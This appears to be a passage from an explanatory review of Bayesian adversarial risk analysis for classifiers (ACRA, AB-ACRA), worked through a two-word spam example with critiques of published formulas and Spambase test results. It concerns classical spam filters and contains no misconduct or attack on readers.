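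A single best guess ignores the chance that it is wrong, which leads to errors in both directions in the two-word example. With an attack probability of 0.7, the most likely original is the message with only "prize", at 69%. If the defender treats this guess as fact, somebody must have altered the message, and since only spammers alter messages, its probability of being spam would be 100%. The user who scores false alarms at −10 would then flag it. But there is a 31% chance that nobody altered the message, and most unaltered messages with both words are legitimate. About one in five messages like this one is legitimate, which is too many for that user to flag them.

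If the attack probability falls to 0.3, the most likely original is the message with both words, at 52%, so the defender's best guess is that nobody changed anything. Her estimate returns to the naive Bayes figure of 34.8%, and she delivers the message. The full sum gives 66.4%, so she should have flagged it if both kinds of error are equally bad. She makes this mistake for every attack probability between about 0.097 and 0.319. At 0.319 her best guess switches to the other original, and her estimate jumps from 34.8% to 100%.

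This problem is worse for longer messages, because the probability of an attack is spread over many possible originals. Suppose a message contains ten good words, any one of which the spammer might have added. Each of the ten altered originals contributes 0.02 to the total, unaltered spam contributes 0.01 and legitimate mail contributes 0.06. The most likely single original is the message as received, with 0.07. A filter that considered only that candidate would deliver the message, because legitimate mail accounts for 0.06 of the 0.07. But the altered originals together contribute 0.20, so the probability of spam is 0.21/0.27, or 78%.

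How the defender takes the average matters as well. ACRA keeps track of the class and the original together. The rule in the 2020 preprint, which also has to work with discriminative models, first finds the probability of each original given the observed instance. It then averages the ordinary class probabilities of those originals:

P(malicious | X' = x') = Σ P(malicious | x) · P(x | x')

For the message with both words and an attack probability of 0.7, this gives 0.687 × 0.828 + 0.313 × 0.348, or 67.7%, compared with 79.6% from ACRA. The preprint's figure is lower because it uses 82.8%, the probability of spam for any message that starts out with only "prize", and ignores the evidence that the message was altered. The preprint assumes that attackers alter only malicious items, so if such a message arrives with "seminar" added, it must be spam and the correct figure is 100%. If both kinds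 of error are equally bad, both methods flag the message. A user who scores false alarms at −5 needs a spam probability above 75%, so ACRA would flag the message for her, but the preprint's formula would let it through.

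## How is an unknown attacker turned into probabilities?

In the two-word example, the defender assigned a 0.7 probability to a spammer adding "seminar" to a "prize" message. She doesn't know the spammer's gains, costs or beliefs, so she gets this figure by calculating what he would do under many different values that she finds plausible.

### The spammer's own choice

A spammer can leave his message alone or make one of several changes to it. Let p be the probability, in his opinion, that the filter flags the message after change a. The expected utility of that change to him is

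p · u_A(flagged, a) + (1 − p) · u_A(delivered, a)

where u_A is his utility once he has paid for the change. He picks the change with the highest total. He may be unsure of p himself, but the expression is linear in p, so only his average estimate affects the choice.

Suppose the attacker gains 5 from a delivered message and loses 5 from a flagged one, and is risk-neutral, meaning he cares only about his average gain. He thinks the filter is naive Bayes and takes its spam probabilities as his chances of being flagged, which are 82.8% for a message with only "prize" and 34.8% for one with both "prize" and "seminar". If he leaves the message alone, he expects 0.172 × 5 − 0.828 × 5 = −3.28. If he adds "seminar", he expects 0.652 × 5 − 0.348 × 5 = 1.52, minus whatever he loses by adding it. The word is worth 4.80 to him, so he adds it if he loses less than that by doing so.

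The defender doesn't know the cost but thinks it is between 2 and 6, with every value equally likely. Costs below 4.8 make up 2.8 of those 4 units, so the probability of an attack is 0.7. If she knew the cost exactly, the probability would be 1 or 0, as it is under common knowledge.

At any cost in this range the spammer expects to lose overall, so he would do better to send nothing. ACRA does not include that option, because it takes the malicious message as given and models only how he disguises it. The share of mail that is spam therefore stays at 40% however good the filter is.

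### Distributions in place of numbers

Only the cost was unknown in that calculation, but Naveiro and colleagues put a distribution on every quantity in the attacker's problem. A random utility is a distribution over what the attacker might gain or lose from each outcome.

| Quantity | Distribution | Setting in the spam tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a delivered spam message | gamma | mean 5, variance 0.01 |
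| Loss from a flagged spam message | gamma | mean 5, variance 0.01 |
| Cost of each added word | uniform | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Appetite for risk, ρ | uniform | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Belief that the filter will flag the message | beta | mean r, adjustable variance |

The gamma distribution covers positive numbers, can take many shapes, and has only two parameters, which the defender can calculate from a best guess and a spread. A mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 give a shape of 25 and a scale of 0.2. The spam tests use a standard deviation of only 0.1, which gives a shape of 2,500 and a scale of 0.002. The paper's formula for the mean divides the two parameters instead of multiplying them, which would give an average gain of 1.25 million with these values. The defender in these tests is about 95% sure that the spammer's gain is within 0.2 of 5, which is a lot of certainty about an unknown attacker.

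ACRA then converts gains into utilities with an exponential function:

utility = exp(ρ × (gain − cost))

The curve gets steeper as the net gain rises, so it describes a spammer who likes risk. The paper assumes this without offering evidence. In the spam tests, adding a word lowers the spammer's net gain by about 0.5, which multiplies his utility by about 0.78 when ρ = 0.5. If he has a 50% chance of delivery, adding a word increases his expected utility only if it raises that chance above about 64%.

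The shape of this curve can matter as much as the gains. If the spammer in the two-word example is risk-seeking, with ρ = 0.5, instead of risk-neutral, he adds "seminar" only when it costs less than 2.60. The attack probability falls from 0.7 to 0.15, and the spam probability of a message with both words falls from 79.6% to about 56%. He attacks less often because he would rather take a 17% chance of the full 5 than pay 3 for a 65% chance of a net 2.

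### Counting simulated attackers

With one uncertain quantity, the defender can find the attack probability by hand. With five, and dozens of words to choose from, she uses Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a probability from repeated random draws. She draws a gain, a loss, a cost, a risk coefficient and a set of beliefs, which together describe one possible spammer. She solves his problem and records the change he makes. After doing this K times, she estimates the attack probability as

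P(x → x') ≈ (number of simulated spammers who turn x into x') / K

Five draws of the cost in the two-word example might be 3.1, 5.4, 2.2, 4.5 and 5.9. Three of them are below 4.8, so the estimate is 0.6. With 1,000 draws, the number Naveiro and colleagues use, the estimate will usually fall within 0.03 of the true 0.7. More draws reduce the simulation error, but they can't correct a wrong cost distribution.

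The paper's printed routine draws the gain, the loss and the risk coefficient ρ again for each change that a simulated spammer considers, so the same spammer can be cautious about one word and reckless about the next. Delivery of an unaltered message is worth about 7.4 to him if ρ is 0.4, and about 20.1 if ρ is 0.6. He may therefore choose a word simply because it got a high draw, which spreads the attack probability over more words than the model's assumptions imply. Drawing these quantities once per spammer would avoid the problem.

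Simulation can also give an attack probability of zero just because none of the K spammers happened to choose a change. The original then drops out of the defender's sum, as it would if the attack were impossible. For small values of K, Naveiro and colleagues suggest a correction:

P(x → x') ≈ (number who turn x into x' + 1) / (K + number of possible changes)

The defender uses a Dirichlet prior, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities. Under this one, every way of dividing the probability among the possible changes is equally likely. In effect, the defender adds one imaginary spammer for each possible change.

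If a message contains 12 of the 54 listed words and the spammer can add at most one more, he has 43 options, including leaving the message alone. With K = 1,000 simulated spammers, an option that none of them chose gets a probability of 1/1,043, or about 0.1%, and an option that all of them chose gets 96%. With K = 20, these probabilities are 1.6% and 33%. The correction prevents zeros, but when there are more options than simulated spammers, it also obscures most of the simulation's results.

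### How much doubt about his beliefs?

The spammer's belief that the filter will flag a message is a probability, so the defender describes it with a beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1. She centres it on a value r and chooses a variance. The two parameters of the distribution are then

δ₁ = ((1 − r)/variance − 1/r) · r² and δ₂ = δ₁ · (1/r − 1)

If the variance is too large, the beta distribution piles up near 0 and 1 and sags in the middle. The defender would then be claiming that the spammer is almost certain of being flagged or almost certain of getting through, but probably nothing in between. Naveiro and colleagues consider this senseless for a spam filter, so they cap the variance at

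Δ = min{ r²(1 − r)/(1 + r), r(1 − r)²/(2 − r) }

The cap on the variance keeps both δ₁ and δ₂ at 1 or above, which stops the density from rising towards both ends at once. At r = 0.5, the largest allowed variance gives a flat distribution, and smaller variances give a single peak. They describe the condition as a "concave" density, which is inaccurate because a narrow bell curve satisfies it but is not concave.

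The defender sets the variance to kΔ, where k lies between 0 and 1. A small k means she is confident about what the spammer believes. In the two-word example, setting k = 0.1 lowers the attack probability only from 0.70 to 0.69. Setting k = 0.9 lowers it to roughly 0.6, because more of the simulated spammers see little advantage in the word.

But k can't account for every kind of doubt, because the cap on the standard deviation depends on r. The cap is 0.24 at r = 0.348 but only 0.01 at r = 0.99, where even a defender who sets k to 1 is nearly certain that the spammer expects to be flagged. The model therefore gives almost no probability to a spammer who has badly misjudged the filter and thinks such a message has an even chance of getting through. To allow for that spammer, the defender has to move the centre of the distribution.

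### More than two classes

Some classifiers must also say what kind of malicious item they have found. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* extends the attacker's problem to several malicious and several innocent classes. The attacker gains only when a malicious item receives an innocent label, so his expected utility from turning it into z is

Σ u_A(c) · p(c | z), summed over the innocent labels c

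where p(c | z) is his belief that the classifier will give z the label c. The defender scales the utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and gives each a beta distribution.

If the defender knows only how the attacker ranks the outcomes, she can draw utilities at random and discard any draw that contradicts the ranking. Suppose a filter sorts legitimate mail into an inbox and a promotions folder, and she is sure that a spammer prefers the inbox. She draws two numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, one for each folder, and keeps the pair only if the inbox has the higher number. She keeps about half the pairs, and these give her a random utility for each folder, with an average of 2/3 for the inbox and 1/3 for promotions.

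This version assigns no cost to changes, so only the list of permitted changes limits the attacker. If there is just one innocent class, as in a detector that sorts files into trojans, adware, viruses and benign programs, his utility multiplies every option by the same number, so it can't affect his choice. The attack probabilities then depend entirely on his beliefs. Naveiro Flores's alternative keeps the gamma distributions and includes a loss for each malicious label, a gain for each innocent one and an explicit cost of attack.

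### What does he think the filter will do?

So far, the spammer has assumed that the filter uses naive Bayes. If he learns that it allows for tampering, he has a reason not to add "seminar". With an attack probability of 0.7, the filter gives a message with only "prize" a spam probability of 59.0%, and a message with both "prize" and "seminar" 79.6%. Adding "seminar" would raise his chance of being flagged, so he would leave the message alone even if adding the word had no other drawback.

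If the defender foresees this, she assigns the attack a probability of 0, and her filter gives the same results as naive Bayes. A spammer who foresees her response will start adding the word again. To predict him, she needs to know what he thinks she will do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on without end.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) connect this regress with level-k thinking, a theory in which people differ in how many such steps of reasoning they take. They advise stopping at the level where the defender lacks the information to go further, and using a non-informative distribution there, meaning one that gives no value more weight than another. Naveiro and colleagues give the same advice for ACRA.

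In practice, both versions of the classifier use a shortcut for the spammer's belief. The 2020 preprint centres it on the average of the ordinary class probabilities over the candidate originals, with rough weights that may be equal or may shrink with distance from the observed instance. For the spam tests, Naveiro and colleagues use

r = M / (M + I)

where M is P(malicious) times the sum of P(x | malicious) over all the candidate originals, and I is P(innocent) · P(x' | innocent). This needs no attack probabilities, so it ends the regress at once. But it counts each original in full for every message it could become. In the two-word example, spam that started with only "prize" counts in full both as a message left alone and as a message with "seminar" added, although any one spammer can do only one of these.

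The table applies several possible beliefs to the two-word example, with a risk-neutral spammer and costs between 2 and 6 throughout.

| What the spammer expects | Chance of flagging without "seminar" | Chance with "seminar" | Attack probability | Resulting spam probability, both words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, whose exact verdicts he knows | 100% | 0% | 1 | 84.2% |
| Naive Bayes, whose spam probabilities he takes as his chances | 82.8% | 34.8% | 0.70 | 79.6% |
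| Anything from 0 to 100%, drawn separately for each message | 50% on average | 50% on average | 0.19 | 58.8% |
| The average over candidate originals, equally weighted | 82.8% | 58.8% | 0.10 | 50.3% |
| The formula from the spam tests | 82.8% | 84.2% | 0 | 34.8% |
| A filter that uses an attack probability of 0.7 | 59.0% | 79.6% | 0 | 34.8% |

The spammer's gains and costs are the same in every row, but the attack probability ranges from 0 to 1. The top two rows differ because a message's spam probability is not its chance of being flagged. A filter that treats both errors as equally bad flags every message at 82.8% and delivers every message at 34.8%. A spammer who can test messages against the filter will learn this, and the word then gains him 10, which is more than any cost in the range. A spammer who can't see the threshold may reasonably make the same assumption the shortcut is based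 on, that a higher spam probability makes flagging more likely.

One obvious objection is that the stopping point is arbitrary. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a defender who reasons one step ahead of naive Bayes flags the message with both words, one who reasons two steps ahead delivers it, and one who reasons three steps ahead flags it again. The authors' rule of stopping when she runs out of evidence is sensible, since further steps would only add guesses about guesses, but it doesn't ensure that her answer is right. The choice of a non-informative distribution also affects the result. In the table, it gives an attack probability of 0.19 because spammers with random beliefs sometimes add the word for no good reason. If the spammer were instead certain that every message had a 50% chance of being delivered, he would never add it.

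Game theory avoids the arbitrariness by looking for an attack probability that stays correct when the spammer expects the filter to use it. In this example it is about 0.14. A spammer who expects the filter to assume this probability will add the word with probability 0.14, and the filter will give a message with both words a spam probability of about 55%. But finding this value requires common knowledge of the distribution of costs, an assumption that Rios Insua, Naveiro and their co-authors also reject.

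A defender can also assign probabilities to several levels. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, Rios Insua and colleagues describe an agent that gives a probability to each of several models of its opponent and updates those probabilities after every move. The spam filter could do something similar. Suppose the defender gives a probability of at least 1/7 to the spammer who trusts naive Bayes probabilities, and the rest to one who never adds the word. The attack probability is then at least 0.1, so she flags the message if both errors are equally bad. This seems better than relying on one level, although she still has to choose the weights.

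### Where do the distributions come from?

Rios Insua, Naveiro and their co-authors start from the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and recommend a security assessment to find out which parts of the system he can see. What he can see directly affects his beliefs. If anyone can open an account and send test messages to it, the defender should centre the beliefs she assigns to him on the filter's real verdicts and keep k small. If the filter is hidden, she has reason to choose a larger k and consider several centres.

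*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) applies adversarial risk analysis to a Spanish document-management firm with 60 people and 90 computers. The attacker is considering flooding the firm's online service with traffic to disrupt operations and drive away customers. The analysts use data where they exist and expert judgement elsewhere. They simplified the case and masked its data for confidentiality, so it is more useful as a template than as evidence that experts can judge an attacker's motives accurately.

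For a spam filter, an expert might find it fairly easy to say roughly what a delivered message earns, how long it takes to rewrite one, and which outcomes a spammer prefers. It is much harder to say how the spammer thinks the filter works, and in the two-word example that belief alone can move the attack probability anywhere between 0 and 1.

A defender can check the result against recent mail. Before any attack, 10% of spam with "prize" also contains "seminar". If spammers add the word with probability q, the share rises to 0.1 + 0.9q. Suppose she labels recent mail by hand and finds "seminar" in 46% of the spam with "prize". She can infer that q is about 0.4, not 0.7, and revise her distributions, but she can't tell from the count which one was wrong. Adding the word may have a larger downside for spammers than she thought, or they may have begun to suspect that the filter accounts for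 it.

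## What if the probabilities cannot be calculated directly?

To compute its sum, ACRA needs a list of the candidate originals and the probability P(x | malicious) of each. Both are easy to get when a filter checks for two words. With realistic inputs, the defender may have neither.

The list of possible originals grows quickly if the defender can't limit what the attacker may change. A spammer who can add or remove any of the 54 listed words could have started from any of 2⁵⁴ possible emails. Images allow far more possibilities: the handwritten digits in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* are stored as 28 × 28 pixels with 256 grey levels each, which allows about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ images. Naveiro Flores reduces the work by simulating attacks on only a random sample of the candidate originals. But he draws the sample in proportion to P(x | malicious), so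 the defender still has to know that probability.

A discriminative classifier does not provide it, and Bayes' rule shows what is missing:

P(malicious) · P(x | malicious) = P(malicious | x) · P(x)

The classifier gives the first factor on the right. The second, P(x), is the share of all items that have exactly the features x. In the two-word example, messages with only "prize" make up 34.8% of mail, and 82.8% of them are spam. The product of these is the 0.288 used in the sum. With dozens of features, P(x) is about as hard to estimate as P(x | malicious).

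Extra classes add work. A detector that separates trojans, adware and viruses from benign programs would need a model of the features and a weighted sum for each of the three malicious classes. Naveiro and colleagues describe ACRA for only two classes, and Naveiro Flores extends it to several in his thesis.

Producing a typical input is often much easier than calculating its probability. For example, a defender can pick a clean message at random from her archive without knowing what share of the world's mail is identical to it. AB-ACRA therefore replaces the calculation with a simulation.

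### Simulating the mail and the attack together

When an instance x' arrives, AB-ACRA repeats these steps:

1. Draw an original x from a model of clean data.
2. Draw a class for it, using the classifier's own probabilities P(class | x).
3. If the class is innocent, leave x alone. If it is malicious, draw one possible attacker, with his own utilities and beliefs, and make the change that suits him best.
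4. Compare the result with x'. Keep x if the two match, and discard it otherwise.

The routine stops once it has kept a chosen number of originals, and the classifier bases its decision on those. The attackers in step 3 are drawn from the same kinds of distributions as before, and the routine does not have to calculate an attack probability.

For step 1, Naveiro Flores suggests an energy-based model or a generative adversarial network, which is a neural network that learns to produce realistic examples but can't be used to calculate their probabilities. So the defender needs a generative model even if her classifier is discriminative. This requirement is weaker than ACRA's because the model only has to produce examples, and one model can cover all the classes.

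The table shows the expected results of 1,000 draws in the two-word example. The message that arrives contains both words, and spammers add "seminar" to "prize" messages with probability 0.7.

| Words in the original drawn | Draws | Spam among them | Draws kept | Spam among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "prize" and "seminar" | 92 | 32 | 92 | 32 |
| "prize" only | 348 | 288 | 202 | 202 |
| "seminar" only | 248 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
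| neither | 312 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 294 | 234 |

Of the 294 originals that the routine keeps, 202 had only "prize". That is 68.7%, the same probability that Bayes' rule gives.

In step 3 of the routine that Naveiro Flores prints, the simulated attacker chooses from the candidate originals of the *observed* instance, but he should choose from the instances he could make out of his own x. In the example, the candidates are a message with both words and one with only "prize". A simulated spammer who starts with neither word would have to pick one of these, although he can't add "prize". If he picks the message with both words, the routine counts an impossible match. The table has 80 spam draws without "prize", so the routine could add up to 80 false matches to the 294 real ones.

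### Why exact matching gives the right originals

Keeping draws that match and discarding the rest is known as rejection sampling. To see why it works, consider a single round. The probability that the round draws x and then keeps it is

P(x) · P(x' | x)

where P(x' | x) is the probability that step 3 turns x into x', allowing for both the random class and the random attacker. Adding this up over every possible x gives the probability that the round keeps anything at all:

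Σ P(x) · P(x' | x) = P(x')

Dividing the first expression by the second gives the probability of x among the draws that the routine keeps:

P(x) · P(x' | x) / P(x') = P(x | x')

By Bayes' rule, the kept originals follow exactly the distribution the defender wants. The rounds are independent, so discarding some of them doesn't affect the others.

The proof also shows that each round succeeds with probability P(x'), so the defender needs 1/P(x') rounds on average for each original she keeps, or about 3.4 in the example. Unusual messages take the longest because the simulation rarely produces them.

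The same argument works if the routine keeps the class y along with the original. The probability of drawing x and y and then matching x' is P(x) · P(y | x) · P(x' | x, y), and dividing by P(x') gives P(x, y | x'). The classes of the kept draws therefore follow P(y | x'), the distribution a classifier needs.

### The missing class label

AB-ACRA, as published in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach*, draws a class to decide whether to simulate an attack, but it returns only x and discards the class. The decision rule then averages the classifier's P(malicious | x) over the kept originals. This produced the 67.7% for a message with both words, when the correct figure was 79.6%.

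The correct average is

P(malicious | x') = Σ P(malicious | x, x') · P(x | x')

The preprint uses P(malicious | x) in place of P(malicious | x, x'). The two are equal only if a defender who knew the original x would learn nothing about the class from also seeing the observed instance x'. This condition fails when only attackers alter items, because an altered item is then certainly malicious. An unaltered item is usually *less* likely to be malicious than P(malicious | x) implies, because an attacker might well have changed it and an innocent sender would not.

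The average can therefore be wrong in either direction. When a message with only "prize" arrives, every original that the routine keeps is that same message, so the average is 82.8%. This is just the naive Bayes figure, when the correct one is 59.0%. A user who scores false alarms at −5 flags messages above 75%, and she would get the wrong verdict on both messages:

| Message received | Average of P(malicious \| x) | Her verdict | Exact spam probability | Correct verdict for her |
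|---|---|---|---|---|
| "prize" and "seminar" | 67.7% | deliver | 79.6% | flag |
| "prize" only | 82.8% | flag | 59.0% | deliver |

These errors cancel out across all mail, so both columns of probabilities imply the same 40% share of spam. A defender who checked only that share would not notice the errors.

The averaging rule starts from the case where the defender knows the attack and can undo it. With two classes, she would then already know that an attacked item is malicious, because attackers alter only malicious items. She would need the original only to tell apart several malicious classes.

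Suppose a file, in its original form, was 30% likely to be a trojan, 15% adware, 10% a virus and 45% benign. If all errors are equally bad, a detector labels the file benign. If the defender then learns that somebody disguised the file, and that the makers of all three kinds of malware were equally likely to do so, she can rule out benign and divide the other figures by 0.55. This gives about 55% for trojan, 27% for adware and 18% for virus. Averaging the original probabilities would leave benign as the most likely label.

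Returning the class that the routine has already drawn fixes the problem. The probability of spam is then the share of kept draws whose class was spam, which in the table is 234 out of 294, or 79.6%. This method needs no extra simulation and works for any number of classes.

Counting classes is noisier than averaging probabilities. With 100 kept draws, the standard error in the two-word example is about 4.0 percentage points for the count and 2.2 for the average. More draws shrink both standard errors, but the average stays 11.8 points too low however many draws there are.

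The mistake matters less when the classifier labels every plausible original with near certainty. If each altered original had been 99% likely to be spam, averaging would have understated the answer by less than one point. In the example, the altered original is only 82.8% likely to be spam and accounts for 68.7% of the total, so the shortfall is 0.687 × 17.2, or 11.8 points. Averaging therefore does the most harm in doubtful cases, where a better probability is most useful to the defender.

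Naveiro Flores uses the same averaging step in his thesis. ACRA avoids the problem because Naveiro and colleagues weight the originals separately within the malicious class. Gallego and colleagues' abstract for the 2024 journal version still describes the key ingredient as sampling originals given the observed instance, and does not mention keeping their classes. Anyone who implements the method should check this step before relying on the resulting probabilities.

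### When almost nothing matches

Exact matching soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows. The malware data for AB-ACRA have 76 yes/no features. If each feature were present in half of all files, independently of the rest, a simulated file would match the observed one with probability 2⁻⁷⁶, or about 1.3 × 10⁻²³. At a million simulations a second, a single match would take about 2.4 billion years on average.

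Real features are not each present in exactly half of all files, and this makes exact matches much more likely. If each feature were present in only 5% of files, two random files would agree on any one feature with probability 0.905, and on all 76 with probability 0.905⁷⁶, or about 1 in 2,000. But that average comes mostly from files with very few features. A file with ten features would match only about 3 simulations in 10¹⁵, so the defender would still get no answer for many of the files she wants to classify.

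Approximate Bayesian computation deals with this by accepting near misses. The defender chooses a distance between instances, such as the number of features on which they differ, and a tolerance ε. She keeps a draw if its distance from x' is within the tolerance. The kept originals then follow a distribution proportional to

P(x) · P(distance between the simulated output and x' is at most ε | x)

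With yes/no features and a tolerance of 0, the routine requires an exact match. If the tolerance is so large that every draw passes, the result is P(x), and the observed instance has no influence. Raising the tolerance moves the result from the exact-matching answer towards P(x). The two-word example shows how quickly this shift can happen for a message with both words, even when the routine keeps the class labels.

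| Words allowed to differ | Share of draws kept | Estimated spam probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.4% | 79.6% |
| 1 | 68.8% | 47.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 40.0% |

Allowing one word to differ brings in all the messages with only "seminar", which are almost never spam. The estimate falls below 50%, and a filter that treats both errors as equally bad delivers the message. One word is a large tolerance when there are only two. With 76 features, allowing one to differ would distort the estimate much less, but it would also raise the number of matches much less.

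The other remedy is to compare a smaller number of summary statistics, which are quantities computed from the features, instead of the instances themselves. If the defender compares 12 summary statistics, each again behaving like a fair coin, there are 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely patterns. One matches exactly, 12 differ in one place and 66 differ in two. A simulated file would therefore come within distance 2 with probability 79/4,096, or about 1 in 52, which makes the method practical.

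This figure depends on whether the routine keeps draws whose distance exactly equals the tolerance. The preprint's algorithm keeps them, but its text describes keeping only draws *below* the tolerance. Naveiro Flores has the same mismatch. With a tolerance of 2, the rule in the text allows at most one difference, which lowers the probability to 13/4,096, or about 1 in 315. The defender would need six times as many simulations, but her matches would be closer. Under the algorithm's looser rule, 66 of every 79 kept draws differ from the observed file in two of the 12 features.

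Using summaries can introduce an error that more computing cannot remove. Even with a tolerance of 0, the routine samples from P(x | summary of x'), which equals P(x | x') only if the summary is sufficient, meaning that it retains all the information in x' about the original input. For classification, the summary only has to retain the information about the class, but the defender rarely knows how to find a summary that does even that.

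Suppose the defender in the two-word example uses the presence of "prize" as her only summary. The routine then treats a message with both words the same as one with only "prize". With the class labels kept, it gives both messages a spam probability of 72.7%, but the correct figures are 79.6% and 59.0%. A user who flags messages only when the spam probability is at least 75% would deliver both, though she should flag the first.

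The figure of 72.7% in this example doesn't depend on how often spammers add "seminar", because adding it doesn't change the summary. The figure is the share of spam among messages with "prize". If a defender chooses only features that the attacker can't alter, a bad guess about him can't make her answer wrong, but she also gains nothing from modelling him. To benefit from the model, she has to include the features he is likely to change.

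When the summary uses 12 of the 76 features, the observed file's other 64 features don't affect which draws the routine keeps, so a trace of malicious code among them would go unused. The preprint's rule runs the classifier on all 76 features of each original the routine keeps, but the 64 outside the summary come from simulated files. If the attacker's options depend only on his own original, two files with the same summary get the same verdict, apart from simulation noise. The choice of the 12 features therefore deserves at least as much attention as the choice of tolerance.

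Continuous features, such as file size, never match exactly, so the defender needs a positive tolerance ε. For small tolerances, the share of draws she keeps is roughly proportional to εᵈ, where d is the number of features compared. With 12 features, halving the tolerance divides the number of matches by about 4,096. Her only other options are to compare fewer features or to stop using rejection sampling.

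### Alternatives to rejection

In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), two of whom also worked on AB-ACRA, reach a similar conclusion about approximate Bayesian computation, which they say scales poorly with the number of features. They test a different way of inferring the original input, which weights each item in the clean training set in proportion to the probability that an attack would turn it into x'. The prediction is the weighted average of those items' class probabilities. This method rejects no samples and uses the training set in place of a model of P(x).

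The defender has to calculate the probability of each attack, but for many realistic attacks there is no formula. She also has to store the whole training set and go through it for every input. The paper describes both problems as severe and focuses mostly on defences that work during training.

It does include a small test of the weighting method on images of handwritten digits. The underlying classifier is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of a single setting. Without a defence, its accuracy fell from 96% on clean images to 6% under a strong attack that uses the classifier's own gradients. One version of the weighting method treats all the sampled parameter settings equally, and it reached 87% accuracy on clean images and 77% under attack. A second version, which gives more weight to the settings that better explain the observed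 image, reached 89% and 81%.

The probabilities were much less impressive than the accuracy. The paper scores them by negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes, so lower is better. On clean images the undefended network scored 0.12, the second version of the weighting method 3.46 and the first 10.18. The paper attributes the loss of clean accuracy to oversmoothing, which happens when the average includes too many training images that are not plausible originals. The poor probabilities are a drawback for a spam filter, because a user who hates false alarms needs reliable probabilities as well as labels that are usually right.

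Arce and colleagues also assume that the attack depends on the original and the classifier's parameters, but not on the class. Under that assumption, averaging P(class | x) over the originals is exact. The assumption probably causes little error with handwritten digits, since the original image nearly always shows which digit it is. It doesn't fit spam, where a spammer and a colleague may write the same words but only the spammer will disguise them. With labelled training data, the fix is again simple. The defender can calculate each weight using the item's known class, then add up the weights of the malicious items and divide by the total weight of all items.

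Simulation-based inference means drawing conclusions from a model that one can run but not write down as a formula. Its newer methods use neural networks to avoid most of the waste. In neural posterior estimation, the defender simulates many pairs of originals and altered outputs, then trains a network to take an output and return a probability distribution over the originals that could have produced it. Every simulation contributes to the training, including those that rejection would have thrown away. The sequential version concentrates its later simulations on originals that look plausible for one particular observation.

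Arce and colleagues call sequential neural posterior estimation promising but leave it outside the scope of their paper. No published work seems to test it in a classifier of this kind. It also seems poorly suited to a mail filter, which would have to repeat the process for each message. An amortised method would suit the defender better, because she could train one network in advance and reuse it for every input.

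*Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) is a paper on such methods that also aims to handle corrupted data. Its setting is a simulator with unknown parameters and a set of independent observations from the same source. For a spam filter, the unknown parameter would be the original message and its class, and there would be only one observation. Robust methods often give less weight to observations that fit badly, which is less useful when there is only one.

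If the defender only wants the class, she may not need to infer the original. She could run steps 1 to 3 many times, save each output with its class, and train an ordinary classifier on the results. With enough simulations and a flexible enough model, the classifier's probabilities would approach P(malicious | x'). In the two-word example, a classifier trained on the 1,000 draws in the earlier table would give a 79.6% probability that a message with both words is malicious, and 59.0% for one with only "prize", without a separate simulation for each message. This method would avoid the tolerance, the summaries and the averaging step, and it resembles the defences that train on simulated attacks.

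The proportion of attacked data in such a training set affects the probabilities the classifier learns. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* trains on equal amounts of clean and attacked data. In the two-word example, mixing the simulated mail with an equal amount of clean mail would effectively halve the attack probability to 0.35, and the classifier would learn a probability of 68.9% for a message with both words instead of 79.6%. A defender who wants probabilities she can combine with her own utilities should use the attacker model to set how much of the mail is altered.

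Unlike a trained network, rejection can show the defender that her model doesn't cover an email. If no simulated spammer would have produced the email, the routine finds few matches or none. A network still returns a probability, which may be close to 0 or 1 and yet wrong. She could keep a small rejection run alongside the network as a check, at least for a summary short enough to produce matches.

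## How did the defence compare with naive and game-theoretic classifiers on spam?

When a spammer can add only one or two words, the defender can list every candidate original and compute ACRA's weighted sum without approximate Bayesian computation. In 2019, Naveiro and colleagues tested ACRA against such attacks using Spambase and its list of 54 words. They averaged the results over 100 rounds, each time training on a random 75% of the emails and testing on the other 25%, or about 453 spam and 697 legitimate emails.

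ACRA took its probabilities for unaltered mail from a naive Bayes classifier, and the baseline was the same classifier without a model of the attacker. Both filters therefore learned the same probabilities from the training data, so any difference in their results comes from ACRA's assumptions about the spammer.

### One added word

In the main test, the spammer can add at most one listed word to each message. For every spam email in the test set, the researchers solved the spammer's decision problem and made the change he would prefer. They set his gains, costs and appetite for risk to the central values of the distributions that ACRA uses to predict him, so the defender is uncertain about the spammer but her best guess is exactly right.

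The defender centres her model of the spammer's beliefs on a particular chance of being flagged, and the paper calls him a worst-case adversary because he knows that chance. But it comes from the formula M / (M + I), which only approximates ACRA's result, so a spammer who could test messages against the finished filter would know more. The spammer in these tests also doesn't target naive Bayes, which has to classify the same altered emails. A spammer who did might do more damage than these results show.

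The table gives the results when a correct label is worth 1, an error is worth 0, and the defender is fairly confident about the spammer's beliefs (k = 0.1).

| Filter | Test mail | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRA | attacked | 91.9% | 1.9% | 17.7% |
| Naive Bayes | attacked | 76.1% | 6.8% (corrected) | 50.0% |
| Naive Bayes | clean | 88.6% | 6.8% (corrected) | 19% |

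In a typical test set, naive Bayes under attack misses about 227 spam emails and flags 47 legitimate ones. ACRA misses about 80 and flags 13, so it makes roughly a third as many errors. It still misses more than one spam email in six, but so does naive Bayes without an attack. Some spam is hard to tell from ordinary mail using only these 54 words, even before anyone disguises it.

The false negative rate of attacked naive Bayes also varies widely between splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for ACRA. The paper doesn't explain this. It may be because the word the spammer adds most often depends on the probabilities the filter learned from its training data. If most spam gets the same added word, a small change in those probabilities could change how the filter classifies hundreds of messages.

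### A misplaced decimal point

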